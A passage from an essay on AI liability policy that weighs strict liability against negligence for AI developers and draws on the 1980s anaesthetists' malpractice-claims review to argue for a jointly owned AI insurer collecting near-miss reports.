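According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley predicted that developers who knew they would be liable would "pay a little bit more attention" to training their models. The worked example shows that liability can deter a company in this way without making it any better at judging danger, because the company only has to compare two sums of money.

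Strict liability in particular resembles a price, like the day-care fines in Haifa, because a company can pay without anyone deciding that it did wrong. Damages for a death are much larger than those fines, but a developer with $20 billion could treat them as a business expense. A finding of negligence carries more blame because it means the company could and should have acted differently. The developmental argument therefore gives some support to a negligence rule, even where strict liability would deter more.

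Many cases end in settlements, but an industry can still learn from lawsuits if someone studies them. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists faced very high insurance premiums because their mistakes could kill patients or damage their brains. From 1985, their professional society examined insurers' files on past malpractice claims. It found that many of the worst injuries came from breathing problems that better monitoring could have caught. In 1986, the society adopted national monitoring standards, and premiums later fell sharply.

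New monitoring equipment became available at about the same time, so the claims review doesn't fully explain why operations became safer. But besides paying for their mistakes, the anaesthetists found a common cause and agreed on what every member should do about it. A jointly owned AI insurer could do similar work, since it would see the failures of every developer it covered and lose money if they happened again. However, the anaesthetists could study thousands of claims, and an AI insurer could not wait for thousands of disasters, so it would also need developers to report near misses.
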